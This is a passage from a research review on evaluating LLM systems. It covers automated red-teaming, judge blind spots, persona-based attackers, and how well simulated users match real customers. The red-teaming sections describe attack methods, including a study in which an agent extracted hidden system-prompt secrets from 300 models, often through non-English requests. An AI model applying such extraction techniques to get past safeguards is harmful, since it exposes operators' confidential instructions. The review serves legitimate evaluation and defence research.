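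Wei and colleagues gave the program and the experts the same budget of 1,000 prompts, but they don't state how many prompts the experts sent or how many hours they worked. A person writing one prompt a minute would need almost 17 hours to send 1,000, and an expert's advantage probably comes more from choosing prompts carefully than from sending so many. The paper also reports that the program's discovery rate, defined as vulnerabilities per unit of time, was 3.9 times that of the experts. But 3.9 is just the ratio of vulnerabilities found, 47 to 12, so it measures a difference in speed only if both sides took equally long.

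The counts also don't show how many vulnerabilities both the program and the experts found. The experts' 12 could all be among the program's 47, in which case the experts added nothing. If none are, the total is 59, and a developer who used only the program would have missed 12. Wei and colleagues could have measured the overlap by comparing the two lists.

Their other experiments show that a high count does not guarantee broad coverage. When they removed the requirement to search every category, the program still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of the six categories. When they doubled the limit to 2,000 prompts, the total rose only from 47 to 49. The formula predicts this levelling off when a search has found most of the vulnerabilities it can reach, even if it has not found most of those that exist.

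### What an automated judge can recognise

To find a failure, an automated red-teamer has to cause it and a judge has to recognise it. If an attempt causes failure i with probability t_i, and the judge recognises it with probability d_i, then the attempt finds it with probability p_i = t_i × d_i. When d_i is zero, the failure stays undiscovered no matter how often the red-teamer causes it. An attacker that learns from the judge's scores will also come to cause such failures less often, because they don't raise its score.

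Wei and colleagues' judge shows where these zeros come from. It searches each answer for keywords, measures how closely the answer resembles stored examples of known failures, and looks for odd behaviour such as unusual length or evasiveness. The program's reported coverage is the share of the six categories in which at least one answer scored above a threshold. Its score of six out of six therefore means that it covered every category on a list the researchers wrote beforehand, and missing a seventh kind of failure could not have lowered that score.

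Language-model judges are more flexible, but they still need instructions about what to count, and they make mistakes even when the failure is defined. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand because an attack can fool the judge as well as the target. *Gandalf the Red* avoids this problem by making players enter the stolen password before they can move on. This check is reliable, but it works for only one kind of failure.

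People can object to an answer before anyone has written a rule against it, as the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study did. People also revise their standards as they read more answers, which Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, call "criteria drift", following earlier researchers. This drift makes scores less consistent, but it also leads people to add new failures to the list. The five practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed, who build products such as banking chatbots, said that colleagues, testers and early users repeatedly ran into cases the design team had not anticipated. The teams then wrote new rules for these cases.

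Human testers also have blind spots, especially if they all work from the same guidelines. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use collections of attack prompts. They argue that red-teamers partly define what counts as harm when they choose prompts, categories and measures. They also note that institutions in richer countries create most AI datasets, and that most red-teaming collections are in English. A person who scores answers against one of these collections may miss many of the same failures as a program.

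### Giving the attacker a persona

Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing red-teamers with a range of professions, ages, locations and languages to suit the system being tested. OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but gave more weight to experience relevant to misinformation and biased pictures for the image generator DALL-E 3. A cheaper alternative would be to tell one attacking model to play a different person each time.

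*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) started with an existing automated red-teamer that rewrites harmful requests using a list of risk categories and attack styles, and added a persona prompt to each rewrite. Two personas had skills useful to an attacker (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs, a language model invented a persona for each request, and another prompt scored whether the new persona suited the request better than the current one.

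In this first test, GPT-4o served as the attacker, the target and the judge. Every persona raised the success rate when added to the existing method, though the ordinary users raised it only from 11% to 13% of attempts. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on six target models, and the two fixed ordinary users no longer raised the success rate. The table gives averages over the six models.

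| Persona given to the attacker | Success rate per attempt | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented expert attackers | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Inventing a new expert for each request improved both measures, so personas are a useful addition to an automated red-teamer. But the diversity score measures only how few words the prompts share. Two prompts with no words in common can expose the same failure, and neither study counted distinct kinds of failure. The historical revisionist persona succeeded largely by moving harmful requests into the past, an attack style already available without a persona.

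Neither study compared the personas' attacks with attacks written by people from the same backgrounds. The 2025 paper says the method isn't designed to reproduce what such people would do. For the 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues had 11 industry practitioners write personas and use the resulting prompts. The participants broadly agreed that the tool should not replace human red-teamers. One said most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking.

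The practitioners did find the prompts useful as a source of ideas. All of them were surprised by what the tool produced from personas they had written, which often included one based on their own life. Participants who edited the prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With 11 participants, these correlations are only suggestive, but they fit the participants' description of the personas as a starting point that a person still had to work on.

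Automation may replace more of what multilingual testers contribute, at least for finding ways past a safeguard. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an AI agent tried to extract hidden text from many models. It succeeded with 300, and for 170 of those, the first technique that worked involved a language other than English, such as asking for a translation. Most of these successes were in French, mainly because the agent tried French first.

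The agent only had to get a secret to appear in the answer, but judging whether an answer would inflame a local political dispute takes more than fluency in the language. Ahmad and colleagues cite knowledge of regional politics and cultural context as reasons to recruit outside testers. Neither the persona experiments nor the language attacks tested whether a model can supply that knowledge.

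## Do simulated users behave like real users?

Simulated users are usually more polite than real ones, say more at once and rarely give up. Researchers have found this in customer service, planning, coding help and online shopping. However, some of the newest models object to what an assistant tells them more often than people do. The most detailed comparison is the τ-bench experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which people and language models played the same airline and shop customers.

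### Measuring the resemblance

Zhou and colleagues compared the customers' messages on four dimensions. Style includes length, politeness and punctuation. Information pattern is how much a customer reveals in each message, and how early. Clarification includes questions, doubts and expressions of certainty. Error reaction includes annoyance, accusations and proposals to try something else.

Each dimension has several features, which the researchers counted mostly with word lists and text patterns. A message counts as polite, for example, if it contains a word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry". If M is the rate of a feature among simulated customers and H is the rate among people, the overlap score is

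100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the simulated customer and people are polite at the same rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a simulated customer scores 67 whether it is polite half as often as people or twice as often.

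A dimension's score is the average over its features. The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores: the four dimension scores, one for task outcomes and one for survey ratings. The task-outcome score is 100 × (1 − calibration error), where calibration error is the average gap, across groups of tasks, between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with real ones. The survey score measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's.

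When Zhou and colleagues compared their three groups of human participants with one another, the index was 92.7 rather than 100, because groups of people also differ. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| Part of the index | Agreement among people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 44.1 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 67.1 |
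| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 48.9 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 45.3 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 61.7 |

Style accounts for about two-fifths of DeepSeek-V3.1's shortfall, and survey ratings account for nearly a quarter. Language models tended to rate the experience more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human than people did, by 55% of the scale.

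The index weights its six parts equally, so a harmless habit can lower it as much as one that changes the test. Supplying an order number before the agent asks for it probably makes the agent's work easier. Simulated customers use far more dashes than people do, which probably doesn't make the agent's work easier but still lowers their style score.

### What the customers did

When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one errand, the customer had to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't say which order it was, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

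Simulated customers also gave details earlier. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, while people used 32%. *TRACER* (2026) describes real customer-service users as terse and tending to reveal information gradually. It found information overload in 78.2% to 87.2% of cases for simulators based on Gemini and on Doubao, a Chinese model.

On clarification, one simulator expressed uncertainty more often than people did, and another less often. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, even when its instructions were unambiguous. UserLM-8b, a small model designed to imitate users, did so in 3.0%. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

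Simulated customers showed little open annoyance. In one airline task, the agent retrieved the wrong booking, and the human customer replied "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and asked for help finding the right booking, but also told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one. GPT-4o proposed a different approach in 19.1% of its messages overall, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues also found less accusatory language among simulated customers.

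However, the evidence on annoyance is weaker than the evidence on style. On the 50-task subset, people and GPT-5-mini each used emotional words in 1.3% of messages. GPT-5-mini changed approach less often than people did (8% against 12%), whereas GPT-4o changed approach more often than people did.

One reason may be that the people in this experiment were acting too. They had no real flight to catch or money to lose, so they had little reason to get angry. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to check each human conversation, and kept only those in which the participant had made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions. This removed careless work, but may also have removed some of the impatience or confusion that an agent encounters in practice. Both choices probably made the participants more cooperative than real customers. If so, the real gap is larger than the one measured.

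The word lists are also crude, because Zhou and colleagues counted reactions to errors across all messages without checking that the agent had just made an error. A customer who says "instead" for some other reason can therefore count as changing approach. All the participants lived in the United States and dealt with one agent, GPT-5.2. When the researchers repeated the test on five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the simulators ranked in nearly the same order, but that test included no human participants.

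### Planning, coding and writing

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found even larger differences when people planned things with an AI assistant. The researchers collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users, who planned a trip, a meal, a gift or how to learn a new skill. GPT-4o classified the users' behaviour, and the researchers checked a sample of its classifications by hand.

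| Behaviour | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Polite tone | 99.84% | 4.71% |
| Only positive feedback to the assistant | 99.62% | 25.05% |
| Promise to follow the advice | 95.58% | 13.61% |
| Average length of a message, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 178 | 37 |

About 95% of real users were neutral in tone, and 72% gave the assistant no feedback. Real and simulated users did organise their planning in much the same way, usually getting an overall plan first and then working on particular parts of it.

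The real users talked to assistants from several companies, which gave much longer replies than the GPT assistants the simulated users talked to. This could explain some of the difference in message length, but it is unlikely to explain the 95-percentage-point difference in politeness.

An average can also hide a lack of variety. If half of real users are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that is always moderately friendly could match their average without resembling any of them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how behaviour is spread across a whole population of users.

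The researchers took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A language model summarised what each user had wanted, and 24 simulators each pursued the same goals with another assistant. A language model then described every user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to answers. A program sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. People shown three descriptions, two of them from the same group, picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, so the groups reflect differences people can recognise.

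Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in group c, Q(c) the share of simulated ones, and A(c) the average of the two. The gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ Σ P(c) log(P(c)/A(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/A(c))

which is zero if both populations are spread across the groups in the same way. As a baseline, Mehri and colleagues compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals, and found a gap of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of the general-purpose models, the gaps were 0.246 and 0.466. A simple classifier that saw only the behaviour descriptions could tell real users from simulated ones with an accuracy of 91% to 99.6%, depending on the simulator.

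In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some of real users' demanding behaviour. It asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors about as often as they did. But it rarely produced their terse, businesslike commands, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users seldom write.

Many of the simulators also behaved like one another, so a developer who tests an assistant with several of them may be repeating much the same test and missing the same kinds of user each time. The size of the gap between real and simulated users is less certain, because the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5. Some of the gap may be a response to the different assistants.

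### Shoppers who leave without buying

Records of online shopping avoid the problem of role-play, since real shoppers choose their own goals and can leave at any time. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested language models on 31,865 Amazon sessions containing 230,965 actions. At each step, a model received the page and all the shopper's actions so far, and had to produce the next one. DeepSeek-R1, the best model that relied on prompting alone, matched 11.86% of the shoppers' actions.

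The other 88% of its actions may still have been plausible, since the model had to choose the same product or type the same search words as one particular shopper. It also saw only a simplified text version of the page, without pictures. Lu and colleagues didn't report how well a person would do at the same task.

The models used filters too often, bought too much and rarely revised a search. Real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average, often to fix a typing error or try a better phrase. After typing "tee conector", one shopper corrected the spelling, whereas Claude clicked on a product. About 86% of the real sessions ended without a purchase, but the models often continued or bought something when the shopper had closed the window.

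In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers who tried out Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, explored more exhaustively than people did and chose different products. They rarely reported frustration.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period of real behavior. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, including what they watched, liked, bought and wrote to customer service. Models had to predict what a user would do next from that user's history. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100. Three people who attempted a sample of the same tasks averaged 56.11, so the tasks were hard for the people too, but the models had room to improve.

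Real customers often expressed strong negative emotions in customer-service conversations, while the simulated customers' messages were mostly neutral or positive. This is better evidence that simulated users lack anger than the τ-bench experiment, because the real customers here had real complaints about things they had bought. However, another language model judged the emotions, and all the data came from a single platform.

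The simulated users were also too active and too similar to one another. Chen and colleagues divided the variation in each user's behaviour over time by the variation between users. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users, so individuals were fairly consistent and clearly distinct. It was between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated users, so two different users were almost as alike as one user at two different times.

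### Why they cooperate

The most common explanation for the differences between simulated and real users is how the models are trained. A base model has only learned to continue text, and developers turn it into an assistant by training it further to give helpful, well-organised answers. An assistant told to play a customer may keep many of those habits. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate users and got better results when they started from a base model than from an assistant, so assistant training may make the user's role harder to learn. Before this extra training, though, the base models were worse than the assistants at predicting what real users would type.

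In a preliminary test on writing tasks, Mehri and colleagues found that a small base model with no extra training behaved more like real users than its assistant version did.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the conflict between the user and assistant roles inside a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on hundreds of real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant. They subtracted its average internal activity as the assistant from its average activity as the user to get a direction for the user's role. Most of the directions for typical assistant traits pointed the opposite way, most strongly those for being accommodating, rational and cooperative.

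These relationships were fairly weak, but pushing the model's activity in the user direction made its messages shorter and more casual, so the direction does affect behaviour. Jeong and colleagues didn't compare the model before and after assistant training, so it's unclear how much of the conflict came from that training.

A second explanation is that a simulated user has its full instructions available at every turn, so it never has to look for a receipt or remember a date. This can't fully account for the τ-bench results, because the human participants could also read their instructions on the screen as they typed. They still gave less information at a time than simulated users did, perhaps because typing takes effort.

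Wang and colleagues found that people generally asked more specific questions than simulated users, except when planning to learn a new skill. They suggest that people struggle to ask specific questions about a subject they don't know, whereas a language model probably knows it already.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found a similar effect in models from the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families. Huang selected WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's real reply with simulated ones. Among real users who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna objected 27.1% of the time in both cases.

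GPT-6 Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it objected 21.1% of the time if another model judged the assistant correct and 48.8% if not. Real users objected 19.3% and 23.8% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, the user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant had agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong.

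Simulators therefore no longer all agree too much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 objected to 50.0% of challenges, more than twice the rate of real users in the same conversations, although it distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as they did. These results show that a model can be too argumentative and still not resemble a user who holds a mistaken belief. However, they come from clear-cut disagreements, and Huang used language models to label the replies.

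The third explanation is that a simulated user has nothing at stake. In τ-bench, the instructions determine what the customer wants, so neither a model nor a paid participant can decide that the trip isn't worth the trouble. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that such experiments can't test whether simulators make decisions the way real people do.

Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in each conversation, a simulator received the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

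Simulated messages were only 0.09 steps closer to a purchase than real ones for customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 steps closer for those who didn't. Simulated non-buyers showed resistance in 13.5% of their messages, compared with 25.1% for real non-buyers, and were nearly twice as likely to be weighing up the offer. The simulators didn't produce false sales, but they kept uninterested customers in the conversation. Telling the simulators they could lose interest mostly shifted the error to the buyers.

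This fits the idea that having no stake affects how simulated users behave, but training could also explain it. Chen also blames training that rewards models for being engaged and helpful, and suggests that the data used to train assistants rarely shows people stalling or disappearing.

### Better models are not always better users

If training for helpfulness is part of the problem, a more capable assistant could simulate users less faithfully, as Naous and colleagues reported. The wider evidence is mixed. In the τ-bench experiment, the GPT models generally improved on the User-Sim Index as they became more capable, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. The Gemini and Claude models did not follow this pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

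Mehri and colleagues found that larger models were consistently better at simulating users in only two of the model families they tested. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model behaved more like real users than a related 70-billion-parameter model did.

The rankings also differ between studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest of 24 simulators to real users in coding, but 27th of 31 on the User-Sim Index. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to simulate people, came second in coding and last on the index. Zhou and colleagues think that models of this kind struggle to follow the long, detailed instructions of a τ-bench task, whereas Mehri and colleagues gave their simulators only a summary of what the user wanted. A developer who chose a simulator for customer-service tests because it did well in coding could end up with one of the least realistic for that purpose.

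## Do results with simulated users predict results with real people?

A simulated user can be useful in a test even if it behaves quite unlike a person, as long as the agent succeeds and fails on the same tasks with both. In customer-service tests, the agent's results often differ between the two. Most general-purpose models, when used to simulate users, overstate an agent's success rate with people, by up to 14 percentage points, and the error is larger for some groups of people than for others. Simulated users are more reliable for comparing systems, but mainly when some systems are clearly worse than the rest.

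### Errors that cancel

Suppose a developer tests an agent on a set of tasks, 70% of them easy and 30% hard. With simulated users, the agent completes 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. With people, it completes 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69% with simulated users and 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68% with people, so the simulation seems wrong by only one point.

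The simulated result is 10 points too high on easy tasks and 20 points too low on hard ones, and the two errors nearly cancel in the average. A developer who compared only the averages would trust the simulation, and might then spend months on the hard tasks while overlooking problems that people have with the easy ones.

Calibration error keeps such errors from cancelling. Let h_i be the success rate with people in task group i, s_i the success rate with simulated users, and w_i the group's share of the total. Then

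calibration error = Σ w_i |h_i − s_i|

In this example, it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 points.

Errors can still cancel within a group of tasks. Chance differences also raise the calibration error, because every gap counts as positive. Two random samples of people from the same population would therefore have an error above zero.

### Eighteen shopping tasks

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, adapted this measure from research on classifiers, where it compares a classifier's stated confidence with how often it is right. They used the retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

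The researchers first ran all 115 retail tasks with four models as the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the simulated customer moved the result by almost 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or its training data may have included the benchmark, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations. Two published τ-bench scores are hard to compare unless the same model played the customer in both.

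For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty. To select them, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each of the six groups. They removed customers' names and personality traits from the instructions so that these would not influence how participants behaved.

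The participants lived in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each did four tasks, two from the harder half and two from the easier half, by chatting with the agent. The benchmark's usual program scored the results.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with participants in the United States. Its average with simulated customers was 50%, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success. The averages differ by less than 5 points, but the calibration error was 15.1. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs (60%), it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

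The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people, who had often misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it.

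A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore concentrate on the agent's own mistakes, but real customers would benefit at least as much from an agent that noticed when they had left something out. Blaming the customer for a failure is partly a matter of judgement, since a more careful agent could have caught some of the customers' mistakes.

### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues divided the American participants into two groups by dialect. One group was White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English, and the other was Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary.

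| Participants | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | All | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English | All | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
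| African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| African American Vernacular English | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. After the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English.

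This comparison is between groups of real people, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the simulator. The simulated success rate of 50% almost exactly matches the rate for speakers of Standard American English, but it is 10.6 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on a single simulated customer would not know that the agent served one group worse. Even the close match for Standard American English comes from errors that cancel out, since the calibration error for that group was 11.7.

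The study doesn't establish that dialect caused the difference, because the two groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways the researchers didn't measure. In conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other group). The way people phrased their requests could explain this, but the researchers didn't test the same requests in both dialects.

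Success rose slightly with age for speakers of Standard American English and fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the gap between them grew from about 8 points among participants under 35 to almost 19 among those aged 55 and over. The size of the gap in the oldest group is uncertain because that group had only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with about 40 people in each of the other combinations of age and dialect.

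Participants in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34. The agent's success rates there ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors are imprecise because forty people doing four tasks each supply only about 27 conversations per difficulty level. If the true success rate is near 50%, the rate measured from 27 conversations will be off by 7 or 8 points on average. A difference of a few points in calibration error between two countries or age groups is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

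### An easier test or a harder one

In the larger τ-bench experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The four models trained specifically to imitate people, which struggle with long instructions, were the only group of simulators that all produced a lower success rate than people.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers give the agent an easier test because they are more forthcoming and cooperative than real ones. This seems to conflict with the results of Seshadri and colleagues, in which people did far better than the simulation on the hardest tasks.

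The studies' averages conflict less, since in both the simulated success rate was higher than the rate among American participants, by about 5 points in the smaller study and by up to 14 in the larger one. The smaller study also gave hard tasks unusual weight. The agent had failed all five simulated runs on one-sixth of the study's tasks, although the same agent and simulator succeeded on about 68% of attempts across the full retail set. If simulation is too pessimistic on the hardest tasks and too optimistic on most others, a sample with many hard tasks will show less inflation overall.

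The agents also differed. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Zhou and colleagues used the much newer GPT-5.2, which may fail at different tasks. The larger study also left out conversations in which the human participants were careless, which probably raised the human success rate.

Another possible reason is how Seshadri and colleagues sorted their tasks. This explanation is an inference from their study's design, and they don't discuss it. They used the same five simulated runs to assign each task to a difficulty level and to calculate its simulated success rate. Suppose the agent's true success rate on a task is 30% with both simulated customers and people. The chance that it fails all five simulated runs is 0.7^5, or about 17%. If it does, the task is placed in the 0% level, and the agent then appears to do 30 points better with people even though there is no real difference.

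The size of this effect depends on how the true success rates are distributed across tasks. If every rate from 0 to 100% were equally common, a task with k successes in five runs would have an expected true rate of (k + 1) / 7. That is about 14% for a task with no successes, 57% for one with three and 86% for one with five. Under this assumption, the gap would shrink from 31 points to about 17 on the hardest tasks, and from 21 points to 18 at the 60% level.

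Sorting could therefore explain roughly half of the apparent underestimate of performance on the hardest tasks, but very little of the overestimate on moderately difficult ones. It would also make simulations appear to overestimate performance on the easiest tasks, and Seshadri and colleagues found such an overestimate across the countries they compared.

The levels were unstable. In an additional test, they told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases and ran the 18 tasks again. Average success fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%, but 11 tasks moved to a different level. Much of that movement could be chance. Even if each task's true success rate equaled its original score, running each task five more times would be expected to move seven or eight of the 18. Measuring success on a fresh set of simulated runs, not used to sort the tasks, would show how much of the gap on the hardest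 tasks is real.

Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by sorting tasks according to the agent's average success with all 31 simulators, so one unlucky set of runs could not determine a task's level. With this method, the calibration error was 9.6 points with GPT-4o playing the customer, 17.2 with GPT-5.1 and 33.9 with GPT-3.5-turbo.

The three groups of human participants differed from one another by 8.1 points on the same measure. Since each group attempted each task only once, chance could produce a difference of about that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 8.1, so its results were as close to people's as the human groups' results were to each other. Yet it was among the models that behaved least like people, with a User-Sim Index of 60.3. A simulated customer can predict success rates fairly well for groups of tasks even if it doesn't talk like a real one. This agreement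 might not hold for individual tasks or with a different agent.

### When the customer disagrees with the score

All these success rates come from a program that compares the final database with the one correct answer. Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had done the job. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the interactions that the program scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those the program scored as successes.

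Some of this disagreement concerns requests that the shop or airline does not allow. If an agent correctly refuses to change a ticket, the program can record a success even though the customer didn't get the change. Among cases where participants reported that a policy had prevented the agent from helping, the program scored 81% as successes. In other cases, the agent may have found an acceptable solution that the benchmark did not list.

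People can also be wrong, since a customer who is told that an exchange went through can't see that the agent entered the wrong item. A developer needs to know both whether the database is correct and whether customers think they got what they wanted. The program checks only the database, and its scores had almost no relation to people's ratings of efficiency, smoothness or overall quality.

Simulated customers can fill in the same survey, but their answers differ from people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale. On a five-point question about using the agent again, its answers were 0.83 points higher on average. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had been completed. A developer who relied on these ratings would overestimate customers' satisfaction and slightly underestimate how often they believed the task was complete.

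### Whether the order holds

A developer choosing between two systems doesn't need their exact success rates. If simulated users raise both scores by 10 points, the better system still scores higher.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, tested this with nine assistants, all language models from 2024 or earlier. They paid 107 crowdworkers to work with an assistant on a maths problem or a piece of writing, such as an email or a story. After each of the 909 conversations, the worker rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then took the user's place, working on the same problems and documents with the same assistants, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the results. The best versions of the simulated user also received a profile of the real person, drawn from that person's conversation.

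The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. This replaces each score with its rank, so it concerns only the order. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are n items without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Dou and colleagues report correlations of 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for writing, at less than 3% of the cost of the human study. These figures compare 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one level of maths difficulty or one type of document, rather than the nine assistants directly. An appendix gives the results for single conversations and for whole assistants.

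| What the simulator had to put in order | Maths tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations (427 and 459) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Assistants on one type of task (27 groups) | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Assistants (9) | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The last row matters most to a developer choosing an assistant. The maths simulator put the nine assistants in nearly the right order. The writing simulator scored only 0.37, which could easily be chance with so few assistants. The result for the 27 groups may be better because people and simulators agreed about which types of document went well, even when they disagreed about the assistants.

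In writing, the assistants were also hard to rank because people gave seven of the nine similar average ratings, between 8.45 and 8.82. Those averages span only 0.37 points, whereas 42% of pairs of people who worked on the same topic with the same assistant gave ratings more than one point apart. The other two assistants, both from the Phi-3 family, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. Ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, was about 0.9 for writing, probably because the simulators rated at least one of these two much lower. In maths tutoring, people's average ratings ranged more widely, from 5.61 to 8.41, which made the assistants easier to rank.

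Making the simulated user more realistic didn't necessarily improve the ranking of assistants. Adding a description of how the person interacted raised the maths correlation for the 27 groups from 0.61 to 0.77, but the correlation for the nine assistants fell from 0.97 to 0.88. A few changes of rank among nine assistants are enough to produce that drop, so it doesn't show that the description did harm. Still, the higher correlation for the groups, which is the main result, isn't evidence that the simulation became better at choosing assistants.

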